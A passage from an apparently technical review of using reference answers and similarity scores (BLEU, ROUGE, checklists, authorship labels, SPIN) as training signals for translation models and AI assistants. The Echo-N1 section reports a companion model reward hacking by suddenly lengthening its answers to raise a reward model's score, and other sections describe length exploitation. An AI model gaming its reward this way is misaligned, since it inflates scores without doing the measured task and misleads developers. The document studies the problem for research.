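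Part of the BLEU gain came from a real improvement in the translations. Before the extra training, adjusting the search to prevent translations that were too short or left out parts of the source added up to 1.1 BLEU on the development set. Afterwards, the same adjustments added only about 0.2, because the models had already learned to cover the whole sentence. Adjusting the search could have provided most of this improvement without the extra training.

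### Whether the reward caused the gains

In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) questioned whether improvements in translation scores come from the reward at all. They trained a German-to-English system with a reward based on BLEU, and its BLEU score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they instead gave every output a reward of 1, regardless of quality, the score rose almost as much, to 30.72.

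The study's explanation is that the algorithm raises the probability of whatever words it samples, and it mostly samples words that were already likely. Over a few updates, the model assigns even more probability to the words it already ranked highest. In simulations, reinforcement learning could move the right word into first place if it started second, but not if it started third or lower. In the real system, the right word was outside the top three in about half of the cases where it wasn't already first. The study reports no human ratings, so its results concern only what affects BLEU scores.

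Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, found that the reward matters when a model is adapting to a new kind of data. They trained a German-to-English model on data from WMT and then adapted it to a different collection, IWSLT, using separate sentences for training and testing. A constant reward left BLEU at 20.35. Rewards based on BLEU raised it to 24.9 with one sample per sentence and 27.1 with five. When the model had already trained on the same collection, BLEU rewards added only about half a point, and a constant reward added almost nothing.

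Both studies suggest that reinforcement learning did little to a model that had already learned from the same data. That may have limited the harm from a biased reward as well as the benefit from a good one. Newer algorithms also avoid the problem with constant rewards. In the one Feng and colleagues used, eight equal rewards do not push the model in any direction.

### Human ratings of BLEU-trained systems

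*Beyond BLEU* (Wieting, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2019) compared ordinary training with training on two rewards, BLEU and SIMILE. SIMILE turns the output and the reference into vectors and measures how similar they are, with a small penalty if their lengths differ. Translators scored 200 sentences per language from 0 to 5 for how well they conveyed the information in the reference. The table shows results for translation into English.

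| Source language | BLEU, ordinary training | BLEU, trained on BLEU | Human, ordinary training | Human, trained on BLEU | Human, trained on SIMILE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 17.0 | 17.4 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 1.02 |
| German | 27.5 | 27.9 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Russian | 17.9 | 18.0 | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.31 |
| Turkish | 14.5 | 15.1 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 0.78 |

Training on BLEU raised BLEU scores in all four languages, though hardly at all for Russian, while human ratings fell slightly in three. The differences between ordinary and BLEU training are small, so the safest reading is that BLEU training brought no improvement. Systems trained on SIMILE got higher human ratings except for Turkish, where their translations were often repetitive. They also got higher BLEU scores than the systems trained on BLEU. SIMILE gives partial credit for synonyms, so it can distinguish between translations that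 BLEU scores almost equally, and this seems to have made training easier.

These systems were weak, with average ratings of about 1 out of 5, so a weak starting point doesn't guarantee the kind of improvement Shen and colleagues found. The systems' BLEU gains were also far smaller. The ratings measured how well the meaning matched the reference, so they are little evidence of whether BLEU made the English sound more like a translation.

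Later results from language models partly support the idea that a similarity reward becomes less useful as a model improves. For Chinese to English, Feng and colleagues found that training on BLEU raised the XCOMET score of a 3-billion-parameter model from 76.8 to 81.7. The 7-billion-parameter model's XCOMET score fell from 85.0 to 82.1, while its BLEU score rose from 18.2 to 23.6. The pattern didn't hold for English to Chinese, where the smaller model lost 1.5 points on XCOMET and the larger one gained 0.4. Feng and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric influences translation style. Without human ratings, it is hard to tell how much of the change in XCOMET reflects style rather than accuracy.

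### Translationese from supervised references

A model can also learn reference style without a similarity score, because ordinary fine-tuning on literal references teaches it to translate literally. *Lost in Literalism* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied this in large language models, which one might expect to write naturally because they are trained on so much text by native speakers.

Li and colleagues had three expert translators mark unnatural, overly literal passages in translations of 200 English documents into Chinese and 100 German documents into English. The translations came from five models, two of which were also tested with alternative prompts. A document counted as having significant translationese if more than 20% of it was marked. On average, 45.0% of the Chinese translations and 51.1% of the English ones exceeded that threshold. For Chinese, the figure ranged from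 36% for ALMA-13B, a specialised translation model, to 76% for Mistral-7B, a general chat model. More than 40% of GPT-4's direct translations also exceeded the threshold.

Asking for a fluent translation in typical target-language style didn't reliably help, and in one comparison GPT-4's share rose from 50% to 53%. Asking GPT-4 to polish its own translation reduced the share from 43% to 25%, so the model could evidently write more naturally than it did when asked to translate. The benefit varied by language, with polishing reducing the marked portion of GPT-4's text from 20% to 14% for English to Chinese, but only from 21% to 19% for German to English.

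To find out why, the translators examined 500 examples from ALMA's training data, which came largely from older WMT test sets. They marked more than 20% of the text as translationese in 40.4% of the English-Chinese examples and 34.2% of the German-English ones. Language models were therefore being trained on references that had earlier favoured literal systems in WMT's rankings.

That alone doesn't prove that the references caused the problem, so Li and colleagues varied the references. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on three versions of a set of about 31,600 sentence pairs. The versions used the original references, GPT-4's direct translations, and the original references after GPT-4 had polished them. For Llama, the table shows perplexity and a COMETKiwi model's quality estimates on WMT test sentences, along with human ranks from 1 (most natural) to 3.

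| Measure | Original references | GPT-4 translations | Polished references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, English to Chinese | 103.3 | 104.9 | 90.0 |
| Perplexity, German to English | 84.2 | 88.1 | 72.7 |
| Human rank, English to Chinese | 2.3 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Human rank, German to English | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Estimated quality, English to Chinese | 80.0 | 81.5 | 81.8 |
| Estimated quality, German to English | 80.5 | 81.2 | 81.0 |

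Training on GPT-4's direct translations improved estimated quality about as much as training on polished references, but it improved naturalness much less. The gain from polished references therefore didn't come simply from copying a stronger model. The style of the references affects how naturally a model translates, though the experiment doesn't show how much of the original problem the references cause. Li and colleagues note that pre-training and reinforcement learning could also contribute.

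One German example uses the verb *aufwarten*, which here means "to offer". Its two parts are separated in the sentence, and the model trained on the original references wrote that some amplifiers "wait with an authenticity". The model trained on polished references corrected the error but used more words than necessary, writing that they "deliver a level of authenticity that is truly astounding". The model trained on GPT-4's direct translations wrote "offer an authenticity". Polishing may replace some of the translator's habits with GPT-4's, and low perplexity wouldn't reveal that, because stock phrases are predictable.

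Training on polished references also lowered perplexity for translation from English into four more languages, from 27.0 to 24.9 for Icelandic and from 56.5 to 44.0 for German, with Czech and Russian in between. Estimated quality rose in all four. This training lowered perplexity more than having GPT-4 polish the finished translations, and it doesn't require running a second model each time somebody uses the system.

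Filtering is simpler because it requires no rewriting. Li and colleagues ranked the training references by perplexity and removed the least natural ones. Removing 20% improved both naturalness and estimated quality. Naturalness kept improving up to 40%, and beyond that both got worse. But they used perplexity both to choose which references to remove and to measure the result, and the human rankings covered only the three versions in the table. The case for polishing is therefore stronger.

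## Reference answers as rewards for AI assistants

Li and colleagues got more natural translations by changing the references a model learned from. Developers who train AI assistants on reference answers face a similar problem, but good answers to a question can vary far more than good translations of a sentence, which have to say the same thing. Two good answers to "How should I spend a weekend in Rome?" may share almost no facts. An assistant's reference answer therefore reflects its author's choices about what to include as well as how to phrase it, and a reward can favour answers that match either.

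### Five ways to use a reference

| How the reference enters the reward | What raises the reward | Style that can leak in |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap, such as BLEU | Sharing words and phrases with the reference | Wording, length, layout, stock phrases |
| Embedding similarity, such as BERTScore | Having word vectors close to the reference's | Length, level of detail, tone |
| Likelihood of the reference | Reasoning that makes the reference more probable | The reference's phrasing, through the reasoning |
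| A judge model that sees the reference | A high rating, or a win over the reference | Length, format and tone, plus the judge's own tastes |
| A checklist written from the reference | Meeting more of the criteria | Habits of presentation that become criteria |

Exact wording matters less with embedding similarity than with BLEU, but length still matters because BERTScore matches every word in the reference, including filler, to one in the answer.

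A likelihood reward scores the model's reasoning instead of its answer. The model reads a prompt x and writes some reasoning z. The reward is the log-probability that the model would then assign to the reference y*, added up over its tokens:

$$R(z)=\log\pi(y^*\mid x,z)=\sum_{t}\log\pi(y^*_t\mid x,z,y^*_{<t})$$

*Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (Gurung and Lapata, 2025) used this kind of reward for fiction. A model planned the next chapter of a book, and a plan scored well if it made the real next chapter more probable.

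Every token counts equally in the sum, whether it states a fact or only affects the phrasing. Suppose a 30-token reference has 2 tokens that state the key fact. Reasoning that works out the fact might raise the probability of each of those tokens from 0.2 to 0.8, which adds 2 × log 4 = 2.8 to the reward. Reasoning that gets no closer to the fact but resembles the reference's phrasing might raise the probability of each of the other 28 tokens by 15%, which adds 28 × log 1.15 = 3.9. The second kind of reasoning therefore gets the higher reward. Subtracting the reference's log-probability without any reasoning doesn't help, because it changes both rewards by the same amount. The problem mostly disappears when the reference is a single number or name.

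A judge model's instructions strongly affect how it uses the reference answer. The judge may treat the reference as a source of facts, a standard to beat or an example for answers to imitate, and only the last directly rewards resemblance.

### What happened with ROUGE

Summarisation researchers discovered the limits of word overlap early. Their usual metric, ROUGE, measures how much of the reference's wording an output covers. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) compared ROUGE with a reward model trained on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. The people who wrote the posts had also written the reference summaries.

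A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback wrote summaries that people preferred to the references 61% of the time. A model ten times larger, trained only to imitate references, did so 43% of the time. Longer summaries explained some of the advantage, but a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with feedback still won about 65% of comparisons after an adjustment for length. Rewarding similarity to the references would have pulled the feedback-trained models back towards summaries that people liked less.

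Stiennon and colleagues also generated many summaries of each post and kept the one that scored highest on either ROUGE, which measures overlap with the reference, or the reward model. As the number of candidates grew, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level with ROUGE. ROUGE matched people's preferences on about 57% of pairs of summaries from the imitation-trained models, but on only about 50%, no better than guessing, for the models trained with feedback.

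### BLEU against human preferences

The best evidence on the other side comes from *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which tested how often the answer with the higher BLEU score was also the one the user had preferred. The test used 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two AI models, and left out ties. Several language models wrote references for each prompt.

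| Method of choosing the better answer | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 60.9% |
| Always choose the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references from different models | 74.2% |
| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
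| Reward model with 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

The paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the larger reward model, while the results section gives 77.6%. The higher figure is probably right, because it is reported alongside the other baselines, but the paper doesn't resolve the difference. BLEU trails by 3.4 points if the higher figure is right and by 1.4 if the lower one is. With 889 prompts, each percentage has a margin of error of about 3 points, so in either case BLEU with good references came close to a reward model trained on human preferences.

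ROUGE and BERTScore did about as well as BLEU. Averaging BLEU with a reward model's score gave higher agreement than either alone, so the two seem to measure partly different qualities.

Some of these comparisons were easy. One user asked for the world's population in 2000 in both Ukrainian and English. The better answer gave 6.1 billion in both languages, while the other gave wrong figures. BLEU can detect a difference that large from a few matching words. We learn less from the test about pairs of accurate answers, where style is more likely to decide the score.

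The quality of the reference matters, since BLEU did worse than the rule of choosing the longer answer when the references came from the weakest model. The reference's length matters too. Gemini's references were 4.5 times as long as the answers being scored, and Claude's were 1.6 times as long. Across the reference models, the correlation between this mismatch in length and BLEU's agreement with users was −0.78. Chang and colleagues suggest that the many unmatched phrases in a long reference obscure the useful signal.

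The brevity penalty is another possible explanation. Suppose two answers have 200 and 250 words. With a 320-word reference, the penalty multiplies the longer answer's score by 1.4 relative to the shorter one's. With a 900-word reference, that factor is 2.5, so the longer answer scores higher unless its wording matches the reference far less well. With very long references, BLEU therefore acts more like the rule of choosing the longer answer. That fits Gemini's result, which lies between those of the length rule and BLEU with Claude's references.

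Chang and colleagues also tested 18,219 examples by subject, using Claude's answers as references. BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code and did poorly on mathematics and reasoning. Equivalent mathematical expressions can look different, and a wrong answer can share almost all of its text with a right one.

### Training an assistant on BLEU

Chang and colleagues next used BLEU as the reward for reinforcement learning. They collected 50,000 prompts, mostly for writing tasks, that already had reference answers. People had written about 45% of these references and language models the rest. Chang and colleagues kept the 5,000 prompts on which the starting model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores. They trained the model with the group-based algorithm that Feng and colleagues used for translation, again with eight attempts per prompt.

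The table shows average scores on four tests of how well a model follows instructions, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, 1,250 steps | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
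| 8-billion-parameter reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Developer's own assistant version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

BLEU was within 1.3 points of the reward model for Qwen2.5-7B and slightly ahead of it for Llama. Almost all of the Qwen difference came from MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations, where BLEU scored 70.8 and the reward model 76.8. On the other three tests, they differed by at most 0.6 points. The random reward rules out the explanation Choshen and colleagues offered for some early gains in translation, where a constant reward worked as well as BLEU.

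But the gains may come more from the references than from BLEU. When ordinary fine-tuning ran for as many steps as reinforcement learning, it beat the BLEU reward on both Qwen models and matched it on Llama. Chang and colleagues point out that no comparison between the two methods is completely fair, because the two use the data so differently. Still, a developer who already has good references could get similar results by fine-tuning on them for longer.

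The choice of reference mattered even more in training than in the agreement test. Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 prompts, using references from one model at a time. Average scores were 42.9 with references from o4-mini, 42.4 with Claude's and 34.6 with Gemini's, which was barely above the starting model's 34.3. Gemini's references averaged 670 tokens, but training capped answers at 512. Rewarding the model for matching them therefore gave it an incentive to write as much as it could, regardless of content.

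### Whether the tests could detect copied style

Two of the paper's co-authors, who had not set up the test, compared 120 pairs of answers from the BLEU-trained and reward-model-trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B without knowing which version had written which answer. One judged the BLEU-trained version's answer better or tied in 67.5% of pairs, and the other in 52.5%. If more than six of the second person's judgements were ties, that person preferred the reward-model-trained version's answers more often. When both had a clear preference, they agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.34, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement).

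Before the comparison, Chang and colleagues removed openings such as "Certainly!" and "Sure!" from the answers. The BLEU-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B began 27% of its answers with "Certainly!", and the smaller Qwen model did so in 52%. Removing them kept the evaluators from recognising the models, but it also removed the most obvious change in style.

That change didn't come from the references, because fewer than 1% of them contained the word. The version trained with the reward model did something similar with "Sure!", so reinforcement learning probably amplified a tendency that Qwen already had. The formatting may not have come from the references either. The BLEU-trained model used Markdown (marks for headings, bold text and lists) in 71% of its answers, compared with 48% for the model fine-tuned on the same references for one pass.

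Less visible copying could easily have gone unnoticed. Apart from the check on openings, the paper compares the models' styles with each other and not with the references. The automatic judge, GPT-4.1 mini, may even have favoured copied style, because GPT-4, from the same developer, wrote about 27% of the references in the larger set. The human evaluation was too small to detect a mild preference for or against copied style. BLEUBERI is good evidence that a crude similarity reward can improve a weak model's answers, but it does not show how much of the references' style those answers acquired. Training on the same facts written in two styles would have shown this much more clearly.

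### A reward model trained to recognise authorship

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, made similarity itself the thing to learn. Their reward model, POLAR, reads a prompt, a reference and a candidate answer. In its first stage of training, it learns to give a higher score when the same language model wrote both answers:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(A_1,A_2)-r(A_1,B_1)\big)$$

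Here A₁ and A₂ are answers from one model and B₁ is an answer from another. Style can identify the model behind an answer just as well as ability can, so POLAR can easily learn to rely on style at this stage. The next stage partly corrects for that. People rank three answers from a single model, and POLAR learns to score the second-best above the worst when the best is the reference. Recognising the author doesn't help here because the same model wrote all three.

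Dou and colleagues then used several reward models to train InternLM3-8B-Instruct, which started with an average of 56.5 on 20 benchmarks. A conventional reward model without references raised the average to 59.7, adding references raised it to 60.8, and adding the authorship stage raised it to 63.2. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same references left it at 56.4. Many of the benchmarks test coding, mathematics and knowledge, where copying phrasing wouldn't help much, so POLAR evidently rewards more than style.

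POLAR's results on human preferences are harder to interpret. In creative writing, it predicted which of two answers people preferred 85.5% of the time, compared with 57.9% for the conventional baseline quoted in the abstract. But it used people's favourite answer as its reference, and the test doesn't show whether it favoured answers that shared the reference's merits, its style or both.

### References as opponents

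A reward can also depend on whether the model's answer beats the reference, so that the model gains by writing a better answer instead of a similar one. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Echo-N1* for an AI companion that holds emotional conversations. They fine-tuned WorldPM, a 72-billion-parameter reward model, on pairs in which the better answer was usually the longer one. When they used its raw score as the reward, the companion began *reward hacking*, which means raising the score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. After about 3,000 training samples, its answers suddenly grew much longer.

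They then changed the reward to WorldPM's estimate of the probability that the answer was better than a fixed reference. Using the reference delayed hacking until about 4,000 samples but did not prevent it. Converting the probability into a win or loss also delayed hacking.

The reference's style probably had little to do with this. WorldPM scores each answer separately, and the usual way to turn two scores into a probability is σ(r(y) − r(y*)). With that formula, the reference contributes only a number to subtract. A lead of 3 over the reference gives a probability of 0.95 and a lead of 6 gives 0.998, so padding an answer that already wins gains almost nothing. Until an answer has such a lead, the model still gains from anything WorldPM scores highly, including length. The evidence is also thin, because it comes from comparing training curves for one task. Zhang and colleagues had more success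 with a different judge, which wrote out its reasoning and compared the two answers directly, and training with it stayed stable.

When a model is rewarded for beating a reference answer, the reference has to be beatable. In *Writing-RL*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write long texts, with a reward of 1 for beating the reference, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for losing. A language model, Qwen-Plus, judged the comparisons. They tried references of different strengths and scored the results on WritingBench.

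| References used in training | WritingBench score |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 83.7 |
| The starting model's own answers | 86.8 |
| Qwen-Plus | 87.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.2 |
| Best available answer to each prompt | 82.5 |

With the strongest references, the model ended up worse than it started. Lei and colleagues explain that it won too rarely early in training to learn from its wins. If a model wins 2% of its comparisons, for example, about 85% of groups of eight attempts contain no win. If the references are too weak, the model soon beats them nearly every time, and the reward stops distinguishing good attempts from better ones. The table suggests that this does much less harm, since the model's own answers worked about as well as Qwen-Plus's when used as references.

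Lei and colleagues therefore ordered several references for each prompt from worst to best and moved to the next one whenever the model's answer beat the current one. This raised the average score over three writing benchmarks from 82.2 before training to 84.5. Mixing the references without a schedule raised it to 83.4.

Comparing each text with a reference answer also helped. The WritingBench score rose to 87.0 when the judge compared texts with Qwen-Plus's answers, but only to 84.5 when it rated each text without a reference. Such a comparison doesn't directly reward resemblance to the reference, but it gives the judge's own preferences full influence. If the judge prefers long introductions, the model can beat the reference by writing one.

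### References as sources of facts

Scoring answers against a checklist is meant to reward the content of a reference without rewarding its style. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model turn each reference into a list of criteria, usually seven or eight. GPT-4o mini then scored a model's answers against the list. They compared this with several other ways of training Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 medical prompts. They tested the trained models on 1,000 more prompts from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians.

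| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating from 1 to 10, no reference | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating from 1 to 10, with reference | 31.7% |
| Checklist written without the reference | 32.0% |
| Checklist written by people | 34.8% |
| Checklist written from the reference | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a reference added 7.8 points, and turning the reference into a checklist added another 4.2. A checklist written without a reference did about as well as a rating made with one, so part of the gain seems to come from explicit criteria. The test also favours checklists, because HealthBench scores answers against them. Gunjal and colleagues describe the checklists' advantage over reference-based ratings in larger experiments as small but consistent.

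Style can still get into a checklist if the model that writes it lists a stylistic feature of the reference as a requirement. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient in the first four hours. The reference uses a formula to get 780 units and then recommends a cautious 150. The checklist rightly requires a safe dose, but it also requires the answer to show each step of the calculation and use all of the patient's measurements. With the fixed weights that Gunjal and colleagues used in one version, an answer that failed only those two criteria would lose 26% of its reward, even though a doctor in a hurry might prefer the shorter answer.

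Criteria can also come from outside the reference. For one chemistry question, the reference was a single sentence saying that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene. The checklist had seven items, most of them about explanations that the reference didn't contain. In that case, the reward mainly reflects the checklist author's idea of a good answer.

Lu and colleagues' work on image captioning shows how much a judge can gain from a reference. Their reward checks disagreements between a caption and a reference against the image. Training with the full reward raised the average score on the CapMAS benchmark from 77.9 to 81.5. The score after training was 77.7 without the reference and 81.0 without the image. The reference apparently gave the judge specific facts to look for, and this helped more than being able to check them against the image.

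Their final model also wrote captions averaging 1,511 words, while the four larger models it was compared with averaged between 351 and 497. The references did not set this length as a target, but a reward for covering more facts favours longer captions by itself. Conciseness counted only as part of a text-quality score with a weight of 0.01. A developer who removes the reward for resemblance still has to decide how long an answer should be.

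### When a reference helps

A similarity reward can help most when the model's answers are much worse than the references. Chang and colleagues in effect tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B on prompts of different difficulty. The model's average score started at 34.3. It rose to 45.3 after training on the 1,000 prompts where its answers had the lowest BLEU scores, and to 40.7 after training on randomly chosen prompts. Training on prompts where its answers already resembled the references lowered it slightly, to 33.4. Prompts with high initial BLEU scores may have short, predictable answers that teach little. But we would also expect this pattern if the model's answers to those prompts differed from the references mostly in style.

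References also help more when facts matter more than phrasing. Chang and colleagues extracted the factual claims from their models' answers and checked them against web searches. On a set of questions about current facts, the searches supported 63.9% of the BLEU-trained model's claims and 56.0% of those from the model trained with the reward model. The BLEU-trained model's claims were also more reliable on two sets of questions with longer answers. Overlap can reward names, dates and figures because they stay the same when an answer is reworded, while mathematical expressions often change. The evidence is less clear for open-ended writing. BLEU training did about as well as the reward model on creative tasks, scoring 66.7 against 67.2, but an AI judge gave those scores and may not penalise borrowed phrasing.

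Finally, references should vary in style, so that no single habit raises the reward on every prompt. In Chang and colleagues' comparison on 1,000 prompts, the mixture of human and model-written references gave the best result, 45.3, ahead of every set from a single model. The mixture also differed in quality and length, so this only suggests that variety helps. References from different sources also need to differ in style. Freitag and colleagues found that a second translator's references brought little benefit when both translators had the same habits, and the same could happen with references from several AI models that learned to write from similar data.

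## Preference pairs built from demonstrations

A developer with a set of reference answers can turn them into preference pairs instead of scoring how closely the model's answers resemble them. Normally somebody has to compare two answers to each prompt, but a common shortcut skips that step. The developer treats each reference as a demonstration and marks it as chosen, then has the model answer the same prompt and marks that answer as rejected. These pairs take little work to make, and DPO can use them like any others.

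The shortcut assumes that the demonstration is always the better answer, which is often reasonable when the model is weak. But the label records who wrote the answer rather than a judgement of quality, so a model can lower its loss by learning any trait that identifies the writer.

### What an authorship label rewards

Suppose a reward model sees two answers, a and b, one by the demonstrator and one by the model. Let p and q be the probabilities that the demonstrator and the model, respectively, would write a given answer. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the demonstrator wrote a are p(a)q(b) to p(b)q(a). The reward model's loss is lowest when the difference between its two scores equals the logarithm of these odds, which makes the ideal score

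$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}$$

plus any term that depends only on the prompt. An answer scores well if the demonstrator is much more likely than the model to write it. Quality counts only to the extent that it helps to tell the two writers apart.

The table gives an invented example with two independent traits. The last column shows how much the ideal score rises when an answer has the trait.

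| Trait | Demonstrations with it | Model's answers with it | Gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main claim is correct | 80% | 70% | 0.54 |
| No closing offer of further help | 95% | 40% | 3.35 |

The ideal reward model would reward leaving out the closing offer about six times as much as being correct. Given a wrong answer without the offer and a correct answer with it, it would assign a 94% probability that the wrong answer is the chosen one. If the demonstrations were correct only 70% of the time, like the model's answers, correctness would not affect the reward.

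A classifier can also be much better at telling which model wrote an answer than at picking the better answers from one model. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) trained classifiers to tell answers by OpenAI's GPT-5.1 from those by a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B. The classifiers used only eight features, including length and ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness. For answers meant for children, a random GPT-5.1 answer outscored a random GPT-OSS-20B answer 91% of the time. But when the researchers used the same score to pick the best of 16 GPT-OSS-20B answers, the pick beat a random alternative in only 62.7% of comparisons, excluding ties. For answers meant for adults, the figures were 83% and 54.1%. The 16 answers were often very similar, which may partly explain the lower figures.

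### Self-play fine-tuning

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, made the shortcut into a repeated procedure called SPIN:

1. Start with a model already fine-tuned on the demonstrations.
2. Have it write its own answers to the same prompts.
3. Train a new version to favour the demonstrations over those answers.
4. Replace the old version with the new one and repeat from step 2.

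The training objective in step 3 is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPIN}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(\lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\theta_t}(y\mid x)}-\lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y'\mid x)}{p_{\theta_t}(y'\mid x)}\right)\right],\qquad \ell(t)=\log(1+e^{-t})$$

Here y is the demonstration, p_θt is the old version of the model, y′ is its answer, and p_θ is the version in training. This loss is the DPO loss with λ in place of β and the old version as the frozen model. Chen and colleagues call the two methods fundamentally different, because SPIN works in rounds, needs no preference data and allows other choices of ℓ. Within a single round, though, the main difference from DPO is that nobody has compared the two answers.

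One example in the SPIN paper is a question about how most commuters in Southampton travel. The demonstration says that it has no access to current data but that buses have historically been the most popular. The starting model wrote that 55% of commuters drive, 23% use public transport, 12% cycle and 10% walk. After a round of SPIN, the model wrote that it had no access to the latest statistics and that public transport was the most popular, and listed several other ways to travel.

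The new answer is better in that it omits percentages that were probably invented. But the rejected answer may have been right that most people drive, as they do in most English cities outside London. The label didn't identify which part of the rejected answer was wrong. The model replaced the percentages, the main claim and the opening, and all three changes brought its answer closer to the demonstration.

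Chen and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter model that Hugging Face had fine-tuned on about 200,000 conversations, then ran SPIN using 50,000 prompts from those conversations. Over four rounds, the model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16, and its MT-Bench score rose from 5.94 to 6.78 out of 10. The first round added 2.66 points to the benchmark average, the second added 1.32, and later rounds added less. Two more passes of ordinary fine-tuning on the full set of conversations added less than one point.

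After one round, SPIN did about as well as DPO with 62,000 pairs judged by GPT-4, and after two it did better. The six benchmarks are mostly multiple-choice questions and mathematics problems, where borrowed phrasing shouldn't help much. So pairs labelled only by authorship can improve a model, though these scores don't show what happened to its style.

### Where SPIN stops

Chen and colleagues prove that once the model's answers have the same distribution as the demonstrations, no further change can lower the loss. Any score then has the same average over demonstrations and model answers, so the difference inside ℓ averages zero. Because ℓ is convex, the average loss can't fall below ℓ(0) = log 2, which the unchanged model already achieves. Conversely, they prove that if the distributions differ, the loss can fall further for some value of λ. Both results assume that the model can reproduce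 the demonstrator's distribution.

SPIN therefore has the same target as ordinary fine-tuning. It may get closer to that target because it also lowers the probability of answers that the model overproduces. But, as with a similarity reward, a model that was already better than the demonstrations would get worse as it approached them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of demonstrations limits how well the model can perform. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes SPIN as imitation that recovers the demonstrator's level, and contrasts it with learning from preferences, which can lead a model to answers better than any in the demonstrations.

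OpenAI's models wrote the demonstrations, although the paper calls them human-annotated. They come from UltraChat, a collection of about 1.4 million conversations generated through OpenAI's Turbo models. The Southampton demonstration begins with "I don't have access to current data", which a person would be unlikely to write. The experiment therefore shows a small model catching up with a stronger one, and doesn't test the paper's suggestion that self-play could bring a model to human level. The authorship label worked so well because the demonstrator was better most of the time.

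A single round can also overshoot the target. With the loss above, the exact minimum of each round is

$$p_{\theta_{t+1}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\; p_{\theta_t}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{p_{\theta_t}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

where p_data is the demonstrator's distribution. Suppose that 60% of demonstrations and 50% of the model's answers use bullet points. With λ = 1, the new model uses them 60% of the time. With λ = 0.1, a common setting in DPO, the odds ratio of 1.5 is raised to the tenth power and the new model uses bullet points in 98% of its answers. Real training stops well short of this minimum, and the next round would push the other way. Still, a developer who runs only one round could end up with a model that exaggerates a mild habit of the demonstrator.

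Later rounds have the opposite problem of too little signal. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, point out that when the two answers in a pair are identical, the loss is the same for every model. When they reran SPIN for five rounds, its score on a set of ten benchmarks rose from 38.56 to a peak of 41.14 in the third round, then fell to 40.62 by the fifth. Ordinary fine-tuning on the full 200,000 conversations reached 42.01.

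Their alternative adds to each pair a third answer, written by the original model, and trains the new version to prefer its recent answers to its earliest ones. It also drops the comparison with the previous version's probabilities. This method improved in every round and reached 43.47. But the added preference is still an authorship label, because the method treats a later version's answer as better without checking it.

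### Starting far from the demonstrations

SPIN starts from a model already trained on the demonstrations, and this seems to matter. Wiliński and colleagues tried the shortcut with and without that initial training. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model using 4,000 demonstrations by GPT-5.1. An AI judge compared each trained model's answers with the original model's.

| Training | Win rate against the original model |
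|---|---|
| Shortcut with DPO | 46.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 79.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then the shortcut with DPO | 82.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then a reward limited to eight features | 85.8% |

The shortcut alone brought no improvement, although the same demonstrations helped a great deal in ordinary fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, GPT-5.1's answers probably differed from the model's in so many ways that the model could tell the two apart without learning what made GPT-5.1's answers good. Another explanation is that DPO's loss depends only on the relative likelihood of the two answers, so it can fall because the rejected answer becomes less likely, even if the demonstration never becomes likely. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. After fine-tuning, the shortcut added three points, which is within the margin of error.

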